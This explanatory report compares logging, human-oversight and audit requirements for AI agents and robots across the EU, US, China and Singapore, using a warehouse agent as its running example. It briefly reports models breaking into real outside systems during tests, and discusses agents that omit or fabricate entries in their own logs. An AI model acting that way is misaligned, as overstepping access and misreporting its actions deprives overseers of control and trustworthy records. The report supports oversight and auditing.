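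The Commission has to add those requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers from an existing law. According to recital 42, these acts must reflect Articles 17 (on the provider's quality management), 19, 72 and 73 of the AI Act, as well as Chapter III, Section 2, which includes Articles 12 and 14. The enacting text repeats this list and requires the new rules to apply by 2 August 2028. Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act within two months, and either can extend that period by another two.

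Article 26 is neither on the list nor among the articles that still apply directly. The EU has therefore dropped the deployer's duties to keep logs, appoint competent supervisors and report incidents to the provider for high-risk AI in machinery, and the Commission does not have to replace them. These duties still apply to the uses in Annex III of the AI Act, so they would cover an agent that ranks the warehouse's workers.

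### What the Machinery Regulation requires

Annex III of the Machinery Regulation contains essential health and safety requirements for manufacturers. A company that builds a machine for its own use is also a manufacturer, so the warehouse operator would be one if it bolted an arm onto a mobile base itself.

#### Evidence of changes

Point 1.1.9 of this annex deals with corruption, meaning accidental or deliberate interference that could make a machine dangerous. The machine must be able to show at any time, in an easily accessible form, which installed software it needs to operate safely. It must also collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration, and of interventions, whether legitimate or not, in the software or in hardware that gives access to safety-critical software.

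Point 1.2.1 requires a tracing log of data about interventions and of the versions of safety software uploaded after the machine is placed on the market or put into service. The log must be "enabled for five years after such upload". If a technician uploads new scanner software and the arm hits someone three years later, an investigator should still be able to tell which version the machine was running.

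#### Machines that learn

Point 1.2.1 has three further requirements for control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with varying levels of autonomy:

- they must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space;
- the machine must record data on the safety-related decisions of its software-based safety systems and retain each record for one year after collecting it;
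- it must be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it stays safe.

The first requirement limits the agent's tendency to take on jobs that nobody assessed, but how much depends on how narrowly the maker defines the robot's task. Defining it as moving sealed cartons from racks to belts rules out making up gift baskets, while defining it as "handling goods" rules out very little.

The one-year record could help explain why a learned model didn't stop the robot for a worker. It probably wouldn't explain why the agent chose a recalled medicine, because choosing goods is not usually a safety function.

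Both this record and the five-year log are kept "exclusively" to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. Neither requirement gives an injured worker or an insurer a right to see the data.

The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". A model that keeps learning in the warehouse clearly qualifies, but one frozen after training is harder to classify because its behaviour changes only when someone installs an update. A frozen model can fail to detect a person in unusual clothing just as easily, so a narrow reading would exclude systems with the same weakness.

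A lost network connection or power failure must not cause a hazard or make a machine drop what it is holding, whether or not the machine learns. Makers must also follow ergonomic principles, including avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration. A job watching a robot all day for rare mistakes would be hard to reconcile with this principle. Where relevant, self-evolving machines must communicate to operators what they are going to do and why.

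#### When an outside body has to assess the machine

Most makers of machines can carry out the conformity assessment themselves. The exceptions are in the Machinery Regulation's Annex I, which has two parts.

An outside body must always take part in assessing products in Part A. These include safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to perform safety functions, and machines with such systems built in. For a machine, the compulsory assessment covers only the machine-learning safety system.

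Makers of Part B products do not need an outside body if they apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Part B includes devices that detect people, such as the warehouse's scanner, and logic units for safety functions.

The Commission can move a category between the two parts. To be in Part A, a category must present a serious inherent risk and meet at least one further condition, such as a lack of harmonised standards or uncertainty about how to assess a new technology. Both of these conditions seem to apply to learned safety functions today, but better standards could eventually justify moving them to Part B. Until then, a maker can avoid the compulsory assessment by having a conventional scanner, rather than a learned function, trigger the stop.

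A company that makes a "substantial modification" to a machine after sale can take on the manufacturer's duties. Such a modification is a physical or digital change that the manufacturer didn't plan and that creates a hazard or increases a risk. The change must also require either new safeguards that involve changing the safety control system or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong. If the warehouse installed a model that drove the arm faster, and then had to add a scanner and rework the safety controller, the change would probably meet this definition.

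### What the draft standards would put in a log

Neither law specifies a complete log entry. Three draft standards supply more detail, one for changes to machines and two for AI systems.

#### Changes to a machine

CENELEC's draft *Safety of machinery – Protection against corruption* (prEN 50742, 2025) is meant to support point 1.1.9 and the related parts of point 1.2.1. Its public enquiry, the stage at which national bodies comment, closed on 27 February 2026. The draft requires makers to store the record of each intervention for at least five years and protect it from tampering, which is clearer than the regulation's requirement that the record be "enabled".

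The tracing log must record changes to safety settings, safety software and software that displays safety instructions, among other things. It must also record its own deletion. Each entry must include at least the type of intervention and something that lets a reader relate it to other events, such as a timestamp or a running counter.

The draft lets the maker identify a setting by a checksum, a short code calculated from the data. If someone changed the scanner's distance from 1.06 metres to 0.16, an investigator could learn from the checksum that the setting had changed, but not necessarily the old and new distances. The minimum contents also don't include the name of the person who made the change.

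The draft excludes normal operation from the log, including events that put the machine in a safe state, such as a person interrupting a light curtain's beam. The log would therefore not show how often the robot had stopped for people or which jobs the agent had sent it.

The draft also sets four levels of security for safety functions. A robot that takes instructions over the internet would probably need the highest level. At that level, every person, program or device able to intervene in the robot's safety software would have to prove a unique identity and have specific permission. An agent able to intervene would therefore need its own identity and couldn't share a technician's password.

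#### ISO/IEC 24970

The second draft, ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), covers AI systems of every kind. ISO/IEC closed the vote on it in February 2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that it had reached the final-draft stage by June, and the German project page *Artificial intelligence* (DIN, 2026) also lists it as a final draft. The clauses below come from the 2025 text.

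| Clause | Main content |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | What a log can contain, general requirements and technical documentation |
| 6 | Choosing events according to risk, timestamps and traceability |
| 7 | Triggers that create an entry |
| 8 | Required and recommended information |
| 9 | Storage and access |

Clause 5 requires the system to let a reader connect related events and entries, but only where this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible. The technical documentation must justify the choice of events and the accuracy of any timestamps, and specify how the system handles failures, such as a log that runs out of memory. A maker could leave approvals out of the log if it could justify doing so.

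Clause 6 makes risk the main basis for choosing which events to detect and log. Entries "should" have a timestamp, so timestamps are recommended but not required. Entries should also appear in the order of the events, where technically feasible.

The triggers for log entries in clause 7 include software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, and users' requests and their outcomes. Human oversight and automated monitoring can also trigger an entry, for instance when monitoring detects that a model's performance is drifting. The headings don't mention tool calls or policy checks, although a tool call might be logged as part of a request's outcome.

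Clause 8 requires details of errors and how the system handled them, according to *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association VDE. The details include error codes, severity, failed operations, retries and escalation, along with context such as times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs. These records would help an investigator if the purchasing tool crashed. But if the agent orders 4,000 cartons by mistake, every program may work normally and report no error.

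VDE explains that under clause 9, a governance scheme determines who can read, write or delete logs. Only logs that the organisation needs for legal or regulatory purposes should go into long-term storage. Outsiders can access the logs if they have permission, keep the data secure and delete it when they no longer need it.

#### prEN 18229-1

CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, whose first part is prEN 18229-1, links logging to the AI Act. Smith says the work was deliberately divided so that the international standard supplies the technical foundation and the European one connects it to the law. The European draft entered enquiry on 28 May 2026, and CEN plans to publish the standard on 30 May 2027. That would leave about six months before the AI Act's Annex III duties begin. The Commission must also cite the standard before it can give a presumption of conformity.

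Clause 5.1 explains what an event is. The draft's definition includes an expected change that doesn't happen, so a missing approval or a recall check that failed to run could be an event. This would help distinguish an approval that nobody gave from one that the recorder failed to log, provided the system had information that an approval was due.

Clause 5.2 requires automatic logging for the purposes in Article 12. It also requires the provider to choose a level of traceability that suits the system, based on the hazardous situations the provider has identified. If a harm would be irreversible, the provider must keep logs long enough for someone to identify the harm and attribute it to its cause, so six months of logs would not be enough for a harm that takes a year to appear.

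The remaining parts of clause 5 follow the system through its life:

- 5.3 covers how to identify events and keep reassessing the choice;
- 5.4 covers storage, retention, protection and privacy;
- 5.5 covers events that concern hazards, substantial modifications, monitoring after sale and monitoring by the deployer;
- 5.6 covers remote biometric identification.

Clause 6 of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) deals with technical documentation and instructions for use. The document's contents list also includes an entry for a table that summarises the events to log.

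Traceability in the draft is narrower than the auditability that Nian and colleagues describe. For Article 12, the draft takes it to mean reconstructing enough from the logs to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. An agent could meet both conditions and still break the warehouse's own spending rule. The draft also doesn't count financial loss by itself as harm, so a log designed around the draft's hazards might omit the tape order.

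How much a provider logs will also depend on its own judgement of risk. The draft relies on a companion draft, *AI Risk Management*, which requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't fix the acceptable levels. Two providers of similar agents could therefore keep quite different logs and both conform.

These drafts may also matter for robots. Until machinery has its own harmonised standards for AI, Regulation 2026/1744 allows manufacturers to use the AI Act's harmonised standards to gain a presumption of conformity with the new machinery requirements.

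#### Human oversight

The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on both logging and human oversight. One of these, prEN 18229-1, was originally going to cover both, along with transparency, but the 2026 draft covers only logging. There seems to be no public draft that covers oversight in comparable detail.

ISO/IEC 24970 would help record oversight, since it uses terms such as "controller" and "transfer of control" from TS 8200 and gives a user's override as an example of an event. It doesn't specify how quickly an override must work. For now, makers have firmer rules for a robot's emergency stop than for stopping a software agent that delegates work.

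### Does the separate route for machinery leave a gap?

The EU justifies the change in recital 42 of Regulation 2026/1744 by saying that machinery has specific characteristics and that applying two laws to it could create overlaps. A maker might have to document the same stop under both the Machinery Regulation and Article 14. With all the requirements in one law, the maker could use one risk assessment and one set of documents, and deal with authorities that know machines.

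However, the AI Act already had ways to reduce duplication. Makers could combine their risk and quality management for both laws, and the check on the AI was part of the ordinary product assessment. Regulation 2026/1744 also lets the Commission limit duties under Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 of the AI Act for other products if their own laws protect people equally well. If the EU had used this method for machinery, it could have reduced makers' duties while keeping deployers' duties under Article 26.

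Losing those duties could weaken some of the requirements the Commission must carry over. Article 19 covers only logs under the provider's control. If the robot stores its log on the warehouse's server, a matching rule for makers wouldn't stop the warehouse from deleting it after a week. Incident reports have a similar weakness, because a maker can't report an injury it hasn't heard about.

The Commission could close part of the gap by requiring the robot to store its own log for six months. Requiring the warehouse to train its supervisors would be harder, because Annex III of the Machinery Regulation covers the design and construction of machines. Employers already have duties under workplace safety law, and the Regulation allows member states to set rules that protect people who use machines. But those rules may differ between countries and may not mention AI logs.

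The Commission also doesn't have to carry over Article 25, which requires the supplier of a model and the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. If it leaves this out, a robot maker that rents a model would have to negotiate for the details it needs to explain a failure, and a small firm may have little bargaining power.

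Critics could also point out that the AI Act protects fundamental rights, while the delegated acts will add health and safety requirements. The Commission must take the Act's objectives into account, but the regulation doesn't explain how a safety requirement would address problems such as a robot's learned safety system recognising some workers less reliably than others. In that example, at least, the unequal treatment is also a safety problem.

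The gap is probably small for now, because it concerns high-risk AI in machinery, and makers usually keep learned models out of safety functions. Article 26 would probably not have covered the warehouse's robot under the earlier arrangement either. The gap will matter more if makers start letting learned models decide when a robot must stop, because an investigator would then need logs that the operator has no clear duty to keep.

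## What do the United States, China and Singapore require or propose?

The European Union has a law that will require some AI systems to keep logs. The United States has no general federal law of this kind and relies on voluntary guidelines, older workplace law and commitments from a few AI companies. China is drafting a mandatory standard, and Singapore has published official advice.

### NIST's work on agents

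The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, develops measurement methods and technical guidelines but doesn't regulate companies. In February 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched a programme on AI agents. According to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, the programme should let people adopt agents with confidence, make agents act securely for their users and help agents work with one another.

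NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) covers standards, protocols and research. NIST looks for gaps and writes voluntary guidelines to inform industry-led standards. It also tries to remove obstacles to open protocols, while the National Science Foundation funds work on the security of open-source software. NIST's research covers agents' identity and ways to test their security. The initiative's stated aims include cementing American dominance in the technology. Auditability comes up in two of NIST's consultations but isn't one of the headline aims.

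The law firm Pillsbury (2026) explains that NIST's frameworks aren't binding but often influence what buyers demand and what supervisors expect, especially in regulated industries such as finance. A bank might therefore require its suppliers to follow NIST's advice on agents long before any law does.

#### The security consultation

NIST had started collecting evidence in January 2026, a month before it launched the initiative. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) covers agents that can make lasting changes outside their own software, which would include the warehouse agent's purchases and robot jobs. NIST asked for evidence about approvals for consequential actions and about how far companies can undo what an agent has done. It also asked how companies manage the risks when agents interact with machinery and with people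 who aren't using the agent, such as a worker walking past the robot.

NIST was mainly interested in security risks that come from the model inside the agent. These include prompt injection, hidden weaknesses that someone has planted in the model, and the possibility that a model nobody has tampered with pursues the wrong goal. The order for 4,000 cartons of tape doesn't fit any of these well, because the agent had the right goal but misread a number. Guidance based on this consultation may therefore deal better with attacks than with ordinary mistakes.

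In May 2026, NIST published its analysis of the answers, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). Respondents widely agreed that agents bring new security threats, that these threats discourage companies from adopting agents, and that established security practices remain relevant but need adapting. They wanted the government to offer practical guidance, help companies share information and promote standards.

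Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a review of the filings, lists the non-profit Partnership on AI, the research centre CSET and the software company Splunk as respondents that called standards for logging and observability underdeveloped. Splunk sells tools for analysing logs, so it would benefit from such standards, but the other two sell no similar product.

NIST reached a similar view in its work on monitoring AI after deployment. It lists fragmented logging across distributed infrastructure as a barrier, and the lack of trusted guidelines or standards for monitoring methods and tools as a gap. In the warehouse, for example, the model's provider, the purchasing software and the robot might each keep a separate log, with no shared number to show that three entries concern the same order.

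#### Who authorised the action?

The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), a part of NIST that builds example security systems with companies, is considering a project on AI agents' identities. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) described the idea in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* and asked for comments between 5 February and 2 April.

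Two of their questions concern audits. The first is how to ensure that agents log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof and verifiable way. The second is how to ensure non-repudiation and link each action to a person's authorisation. Non-repudiation means having evidence strong enough that someone who performed or authorised an action can't credibly deny it later.

Shared passwords make this impossible. Suppose the warehouse agent logs in to the supplier's website as the supervisor and orders 4,000 cartons. The supplier's records will show that she placed the order, and she may have no way to prove that she didn't. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two of the engineers behind the project, reports that people commonly share their own credentials with agents. The engineers want each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, as the AIMS draft proposes, and would link these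 to the person or system that operates it.

Separate identities would help an auditor find out which agent placed the order. But a valid approval under the supervisor's name shows only that someone with her credentials approved the order, not that she read it. Like Shi and DiFranzo, the engineers warn that too many requests lead people to approve by reflex. They add that this undermines the accountability the approvals were meant to provide. Attackers already exploit the same weakness by sending people repeated log-in requests until they accept one. As a remedy, AI companies are developing an approved "flight plan", in which a person agrees to a set of actions in advance rather than to each one separately.

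Booth and colleagues don't define the "intent" that an agent should log. It could mean the tool call the agent proposed or the agent's written explanation, which is weaker evidence. A standard would have to specify which one it requires.

A log can also create a security risk. The NIST engineers point out that companies often leave keys and access tokens unprotected in files and logs. If the warehouse recorded every tool call in full, including the credentials, anyone who could read the log could buy from the supplier. The recorder should therefore store an identifier in place of the credentials.

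The concept paper proposes building on existing standards. OAuth, for example, lets a person give software limited access to a service without handing over a password. SPIFFE gives each running program an identity that other software can check. SCIM automates creating and removing identities across several systems, so it could help an operator cut off an agent everywhere after a stop. Another candidate, Next Generation Access Control, lets an operator write access rules that depend on the attributes of the user and the resource, and change them when certain events occur.

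These tools work best when the operator can predict what an agent will need. Booth and colleagues ask how to give an agent the least access necessary when nobody can fully foresee its actions. They also ask how to handle an agent that combines data from several sources, since the result may be more sensitive than any of its parts. For example, a supervisor might be allowed to see each worker's shifts and each robot's stops, but not a list of the workers who most often get in a robot's way.

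The project would begin with agents that a company runs inside its own systems. The suggested examples are office work, computer security and software development, none of which involves a robot. The first phase would exclude outside agents from untrusted sources. If the tape supplier's sales agent negotiated with the warehouse's purchasing agent, the supplier's agent might be outside the project.

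If the project goes ahead, it should produce a practice guide based on a working example built by engineers in the NCCoE's laboratories. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* reports that the centre has published a summary of the comments and opened an online resource hub. It still describes the project as a possibility and invites comments, so operators don't yet have a finished guide.

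#### Security controls for agents

NIST already has detailed advice on logs in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security and privacy controls for information systems. One family of controls deals with audit records, including what they should contain, how to protect them and how long to keep them. The non-repudiation control covers actions by a person or by a process acting for a person, and an agent that buys tape for a supervisor seems to be such a process. Federal agencies have to use the catalogue for most of their systems, but private companies generally don't unless a contract requires it.

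NIST plans to adapt the catalogue to AI through overlays. Its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls and extra guidance, made by tailoring a standard baseline. An overlay for agents could, for example, explain which tool calls count as events that must be logged. Such an overlay could matter more than NIST's other work on agents, because agencies already have procedures for applying the catalogue and checking compliance.

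NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five proposed overlays, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents. NIST presented the plan in August 2025 and released an annotated outline for predictive AI in January 2026. It renamed the project on 20 October 2026 because an executive order required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The updated page still lists the agent overlays as proposals and does not link to a draft of either.

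#### Drafts on documentation and testing

NIST has also written two drafts that apply to AI more broadly. One, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (NIST AI 300-1; Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), offers templates for describing datasets and models to the public, and covers matters such as a model's intended use, training and evaluation. The basic model template has eight main fields, of which only the one that identifies the model is compulsory. An optional field on maintenance and monitoring can explain how a provider deals with incidents. A default profile adds more detailed requirements, but an organisation may choose a different profile.

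The draft doesn't cover complete AI systems. It defines a model as its architecture and parameters, so the documentation can omit the tools, filters and policy checks around it. Suppose two warehouses use the same model, but only one has a policy enforcement point that holds purchases above €5,000 for approval. The same document would describe the model in both, although the agent in the other warehouse could spend far more without approval.

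Amironesei and Dunietz justify this limit by saying that documentation of whole systems is less mature and that there is too little research to support a standard. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, disagrees about the research. According to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*, the group found several research frameworks for documenting systems and argued that many of AI's most significant risks come from how components interact. That objection is especially strong for agents, because a model can't buy or move anything without the software around it. But the group asked only for a clear commitment to cover whole systems later, and the draft already leaves them to future work.

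NIST calls the document a "zero draft", a detailed proposal that it gives to a private standards body and expects to change during the consensus process. This one would go to the committee that represents the United States in the joint ISO and IEC group on AI. If that committee and the international group both accept it, the group will develop it like any other standard, with NIST as one of many participants. The resulting standard would be voluntary.

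The other draft, NIST AI 200-2, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), is about testing and does include agents. It presents a four-stage method for designing an assessment (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). An organisation decides what it wants to learn about a system, then chooses test events and tools that will produce the data it needs. The warehouse operator could use the method to design a drill that measures how many bad purchases its supervisor catches, or how quickly a stop reaches every sub-agent.

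*NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) emphasises this flexibility. The flexibility lets a hospital and a warehouse use the same method, but it also means that an operator's claim to have followed the framework is uninformative by itself. One warehouse might test only whether its agent completes orders, while another tests whether people can stop it. A buyer would need to ask what each operator measured and what result it required.

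NIST is preparing a separate zero draft on testing, which was still an outline at the end of July 2026. It will provide a general approach and won't focus on particular test methods, so it probably won't set a maximum stopping time for agents either.

### How American workplace law treats robots

A worker near the warehouse robot has stronger legal protection than a company whose agent wastes money. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) can inspect a warehouse, propose fines and require the employer to correct a hazard. Many states run their own programmes, which must be at least as effective as the federal one.

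OSHA has no standard specifically for robots, so it uses rules that cover machinery in general. Its guarding rule requires employers to protect people from moving parts and from places where a machine could trap them. Its lockout rule generally requires employers to disconnect a machine from its energy sources and lock it that way before anyone does servicing during which an unexpected start could cause injury. A push button doesn't count as disconnecting the energy, so a technician who reaches into the gripper can't rely on the supervisor's software stop, however quickly it works.

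OSHA can use the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 for hazards that no specific rule covers. The clause requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are causing, or are likely to cause, death or serious physical harm. If an employer contests a citation, OSHA must show that such a hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognised it, and that there was a feasible way to remove or reduce it.

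The American robot standard, R15.06, can provide evidence on the last two points, because a published standard shows that industry experts know about a hazard and have agreed on a remedy. An employer that ran a fast arm beside a walkway with no protective stop would find it hard to argue that nobody had recognised the danger. Because Part 3 of R15.06 addresses users of robot cells, OSHA could also use the standard as evidence against a warehouse operator that left the integration to another firm. R15.06 is a voluntary consensus standard, so OSHA can't penalise an employer simply for departing from it. To make it directly enforceable, OSHA would have to adopt it through formal rule-making, and employers would then have to follow the edition named in the rule.

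Standards help less with hazards that come from the agent's decisions. If the agent repeatedly sent the robot down a crowded aisle, OSHA could point to the familiar danger of a collision. If the agent created a task that nobody had assessed, and the task exposed a worker to a chemical, the employer might argue that the industry hadn't yet recognised this way of causing harm. OSHA could reply that the chemical was a recognised hazard regardless of who or what chose the task.

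OSHA's record-keeping rules cover injuries rather than machines' decisions. Most warehouses with more than ten employees must record serious work-related injuries and keep the records for five years. Employers must report a worker's death within eight hours, and an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission within 24 hours. An injury record might show that the arm broke a worker's wrist on 3 March, but it wouldn't show what job the agent had sent or whether anyone had approved it.

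During an investigation, OSHA can demand records that the employer already has, including logs of tool calls, but its general rules don't require employers to create such logs. OSHA normally has six months after a violation to issue a citation. A warehouse that overwrote its robot data every week could therefore destroy useful evidence well before that deadline, perhaps unintentionally.

Workplace law also protects only workers. If the robot ships a recalled medicine and a customer's child becomes ill, the case falls under product and medicines law, even though it may involve the same agent and the same missing log.

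### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. Reuters (2026) reported the accord's first deadlines in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

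None of these steps sets a requirement for agents' logs. The minimum standards could include one, because an auditor can't check how a company controls its agents without records of what they did. Even then, the commitment would apply to the six companies and not to a warehouse that rents a model from one of them. The warehouse would benefit only if that company passed on the records or built better logging into its product.

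### China's standards for humanoids and embodied AI

China's national standards with the code GB are mandatory, and its Standardization Law bans companies from making, selling or importing products that don't meet them. Standards with the code GB/T are recommendations, but a law or contract can make them compulsory.

In 2026 China published a standard system for humanoid robots and embodied AI (AI that acts through a physical body). The system is a plan for a family of standards in six parts, which cover common foundations, computing and "brain-like" intelligence, limbs and components, complete machines, applications, and safety and ethics. Covering the model, body and application in one plan could avoid some of the gaps between ISO's separate robot standards. But the plan sets no test for robots to pass. A maker's obligations depend on the standards that committees write under it and on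 whether each one is mandatory.

The industry ministry's draft ethics standard of December 2026 is meant to be mandatory. It has provisions on a tamper-proof identity and an off switch, so it is relevant to both records and override.

A tamper-proof identity would help an investigator establish which machine was involved in an accident, even if someone had removed its label or altered its software. Unlike a log, it wouldn't show who had requested or approved the robot's job.

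A law requiring an off switch would guarantee people a way to override the machine. But cutting the power can be dangerous, so the law would work better if it also required the machine to reach a safe state. It would need to cover the agent's software too.

The draft isn't binding yet. Companies will have to comply only after the authorities approve and publish a final text and it takes effect. If the ministry keeps both provisions, foreign manufacturers that sell covered products in China will also have to meet them, which could make the standard influential elsewhere.

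### Singapore's advice on agents

Singapore has an official framework on agents and a separate document from researchers. The government's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the official one, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, in January 2026. Companies don't have to follow it, but they remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

The framework advises companies to assess and limit the risks before they deploy an agent, and to make people meaningfully accountable for it. It also advises them to apply technical controls throughout the agent's life and to help users use it responsibly. Companies should restrict which tools and data an agent can reach, test it before deployment and monitor it afterwards. They should also decide in advance when a person has to approve an action, especially if the action is irreversible or the stakes are high.

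This advice covers much of what the warehouse needs. The operator would give the agent access only to approved suppliers, require the supervisor's approval for large orders, and watch for unusual purchases. Companies can already use the framework, unlike NIST's consultations. But it is guidance for organisations rather than a product standard, and it sets no fixed list of log fields or maximum stopping time for an auditor to check. Two companies could reasonably claim to follow it while keeping very different records.

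The 2026 Singapore Consensus comes from researchers and is not government policy, despite its name. Its auditability principle divides the work between AI developers and the organisations that deploy their systems.

Such a division makes sense for the warehouse because neither side can produce a complete record alone. The developer decides what the agent's software can record, such as model versions, tool calls and the results of policy checks. The operator knows which supervisor may approve a purchase, when the list of recalled goods last changed and how long the warehouse keeps its logs. The operator may be unable to add a field for approvals if the developer doesn't provide one, and the developer's design won't help an investigator if the operator turns logging off.

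When the division of work is voluntary, however, each side can claim that the other was responsible for a missing record. The warehouse operator could prevent this by listing in its contract the fields the developer must supply and the records the operator must keep.

### How the jurisdictions compare

| Jurisdiction and measure | Log | Policy check | Override | Binding or voluntary | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
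| United States: NIST's work on agents | Questions about tamper-proof logs and links to human authorisation | Possible project on agents' identities and permissions | Questions about approvals and rollback | Voluntary | Began January 2026; no agent overlay yet |
| United States: workplace law | Injury records, but no general duty to log tool calls | No specific rule for agents | Guarding, lockout and the general duty to address recognised hazards | Binding on employers | In force |
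| United States: White House accord | Not among the announced steps | Not among the announced steps | Not among the announced steps | Voluntary | Auditors by 31 December 2026; minimum controls by 31 January 2027 |
| European Union: AI Act and Machinery Regulation | Automatic logs for high-risk AI; records of changes to machines' safety software | Self-evolving machines must stay within their defined task and space | People must be able to oversee and stop high-risk AI | Binding | Machinery from 20 January 2027; high-risk AI from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
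| China: humanoid and embodied AI standard system | Left to individual standards | Left to individual standards | Left to individual standards | A plan; each standard has its own status | 2026 |
| China: draft ethics standard | Tamper-proof identity, which is not a log of actions | Not covered by the identity or off-switch provisions | Off switch | Mandatory once final and in effect | Draft of December 2026 |
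| Singapore: framework for agentic AI | Monitoring after deployment | Limits on tools and data | Human approval at chosen points | Voluntary | January 2026 |

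## Who does the auditing, and what have investigations been able to establish?

A log is useful only if somebody examines it. The examiner could be the company that built the agent, a customer, a government inspector or a judge. Each sees different records and has a different question to answer.

| Checker | Question | What they can usually see | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The maker | Does our product work as we intended? | Nearly all its own records | It judges its own work |
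| A certification or notified body | Does the organisation or product meet a standard or law? | Documents, interviews, samples and tests | It usually finishes before anything goes wrong |
| A buyer's auditor | Did the supplier keep its promises? | Whatever the contract allows | It can't demand anything else |
| A regulator | Did anyone break the law? | Existing records, which it can often demand | It enforces only certain laws |
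| An accident investigator | What happened, and why? | The site, the machine, witnesses and surviving logs | Someone may have overwritten the evidence |
| A court | Who is liable? | What the parties produce | Someone has to sue first |

A notified body is an outside organization that an EU member state has designated to assess products under a particular law. Certification bodies also issue certificates for voluntary standards.

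The maker has the most access but can still miss things. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems during tests, and found three. Preparing for an outside review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uncovered a fourth before METR had read anything, because staff collecting the transcripts came across a set that the search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

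### What a management certificate shows

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management standard for organisations that develop, provide or use AI. A certification body checks the organisation's policies and risk assessments, interviews staff and examines a sample of records. A certificate usually lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year.

One of the standard's controls on logging requires the organisation to decide when to record events, including at least while the system is in use. But the control doesn't list which fields to record, and an organisation can leave the control out if it justifies doing so.

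An auditor could therefore confirm that the warehouse has a procedure for logging purchases and that a few sample orders followed it. The certificate wouldn't show whether a supervisor approved the order for 4,000 cartons of tape. A buyer may still reasonably prefer a certified supplier, because somebody there is probably responsible for the log and would notice if it stopped working.

### Which claims can an auditor test?

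Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, extend the auditability framework of Nian and colleagues from single actions to general claims, such as "a person approves every external email". An auditor can test such a claim only if it specifies four things before anyone reads the records:

- the policy and its version;
- the actions and the period it covers;
- the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one;
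- the rule for reaching a verdict.

The claim "Our agent is safe" specifies none of these. A claim that every action met a policy is "contradicted" if the records prove that even one action broke the policy. It is "supported" only if the auditor can show that the records captured every relevant action and that each one complied. Otherwise it is "undecidable", and the auditor should name the missing record.

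Zhao and colleagues prove that an agent's own log can't show by itself that the agent committed no violations if the agent could have left one out. If two warehouse agents have identical logs, but one also made an unapproved purchase and didn't record it, someone who reads only the logs can't tell which agent did so. Signatures and hash chains don't help, because every entry in both logs is genuine. In an experiment that Zhao and colleagues cite, a hash chain on the log that an agent's software kept about itself caught none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside that software caught all 28.

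The paper applies this method to six common claims:

| Claim | Records that could settle it | What stays out of reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The running agent is the one we documented | Version numbers of the model, tools and controls, from the run and from the documents | Whether the model's documentation covers the controls around it |
| Every external action is logged | The agent's log, matched in both directions with a record the agent doesn't write | Actions that bypassed every recorded path |
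| A person approves every external message | Approvals from a separate server that name the exact action | What the person understood, and who is legally responsible |
| The agent follows policy P | The policy version in force, with records of actions and approvals | Rules that need judgement, such as "disclose no identifying information" |
| Our logs are complete and tamper-proof | Hashes that an outsider holds, and a second record of the same events | Whether anyone could tamper with the log; events with no second record |
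| Our evaluation shows that the agent catches excessive permissions | The version tested, results for each data source and a comparison with a trivial method | Whether the result holds in a new workplace |

All the other evidence depends on the running agent matching its documents, because every test report or certificate describes a particular version. Suppose an evaluator tests the warehouse agent with a €5,000 spending limit, and someone later raises the limit to €50,000 or the provider updates the model. The report is still accurate about the old version but no longer shows what the new one does. Each run's record should therefore identify the model, the tool descriptions and the rules in force. A settings file that includes an approval step shows only that someone configured the step.

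Evaluation scores can also mislead without a baseline. Zhao and colleagues looked at a combination of five rules for spotting agents with more permissions than they need. It scored 0.654 out of 1, compared with 0.601 for flagging every agent.

#### Testing a claim about purchases

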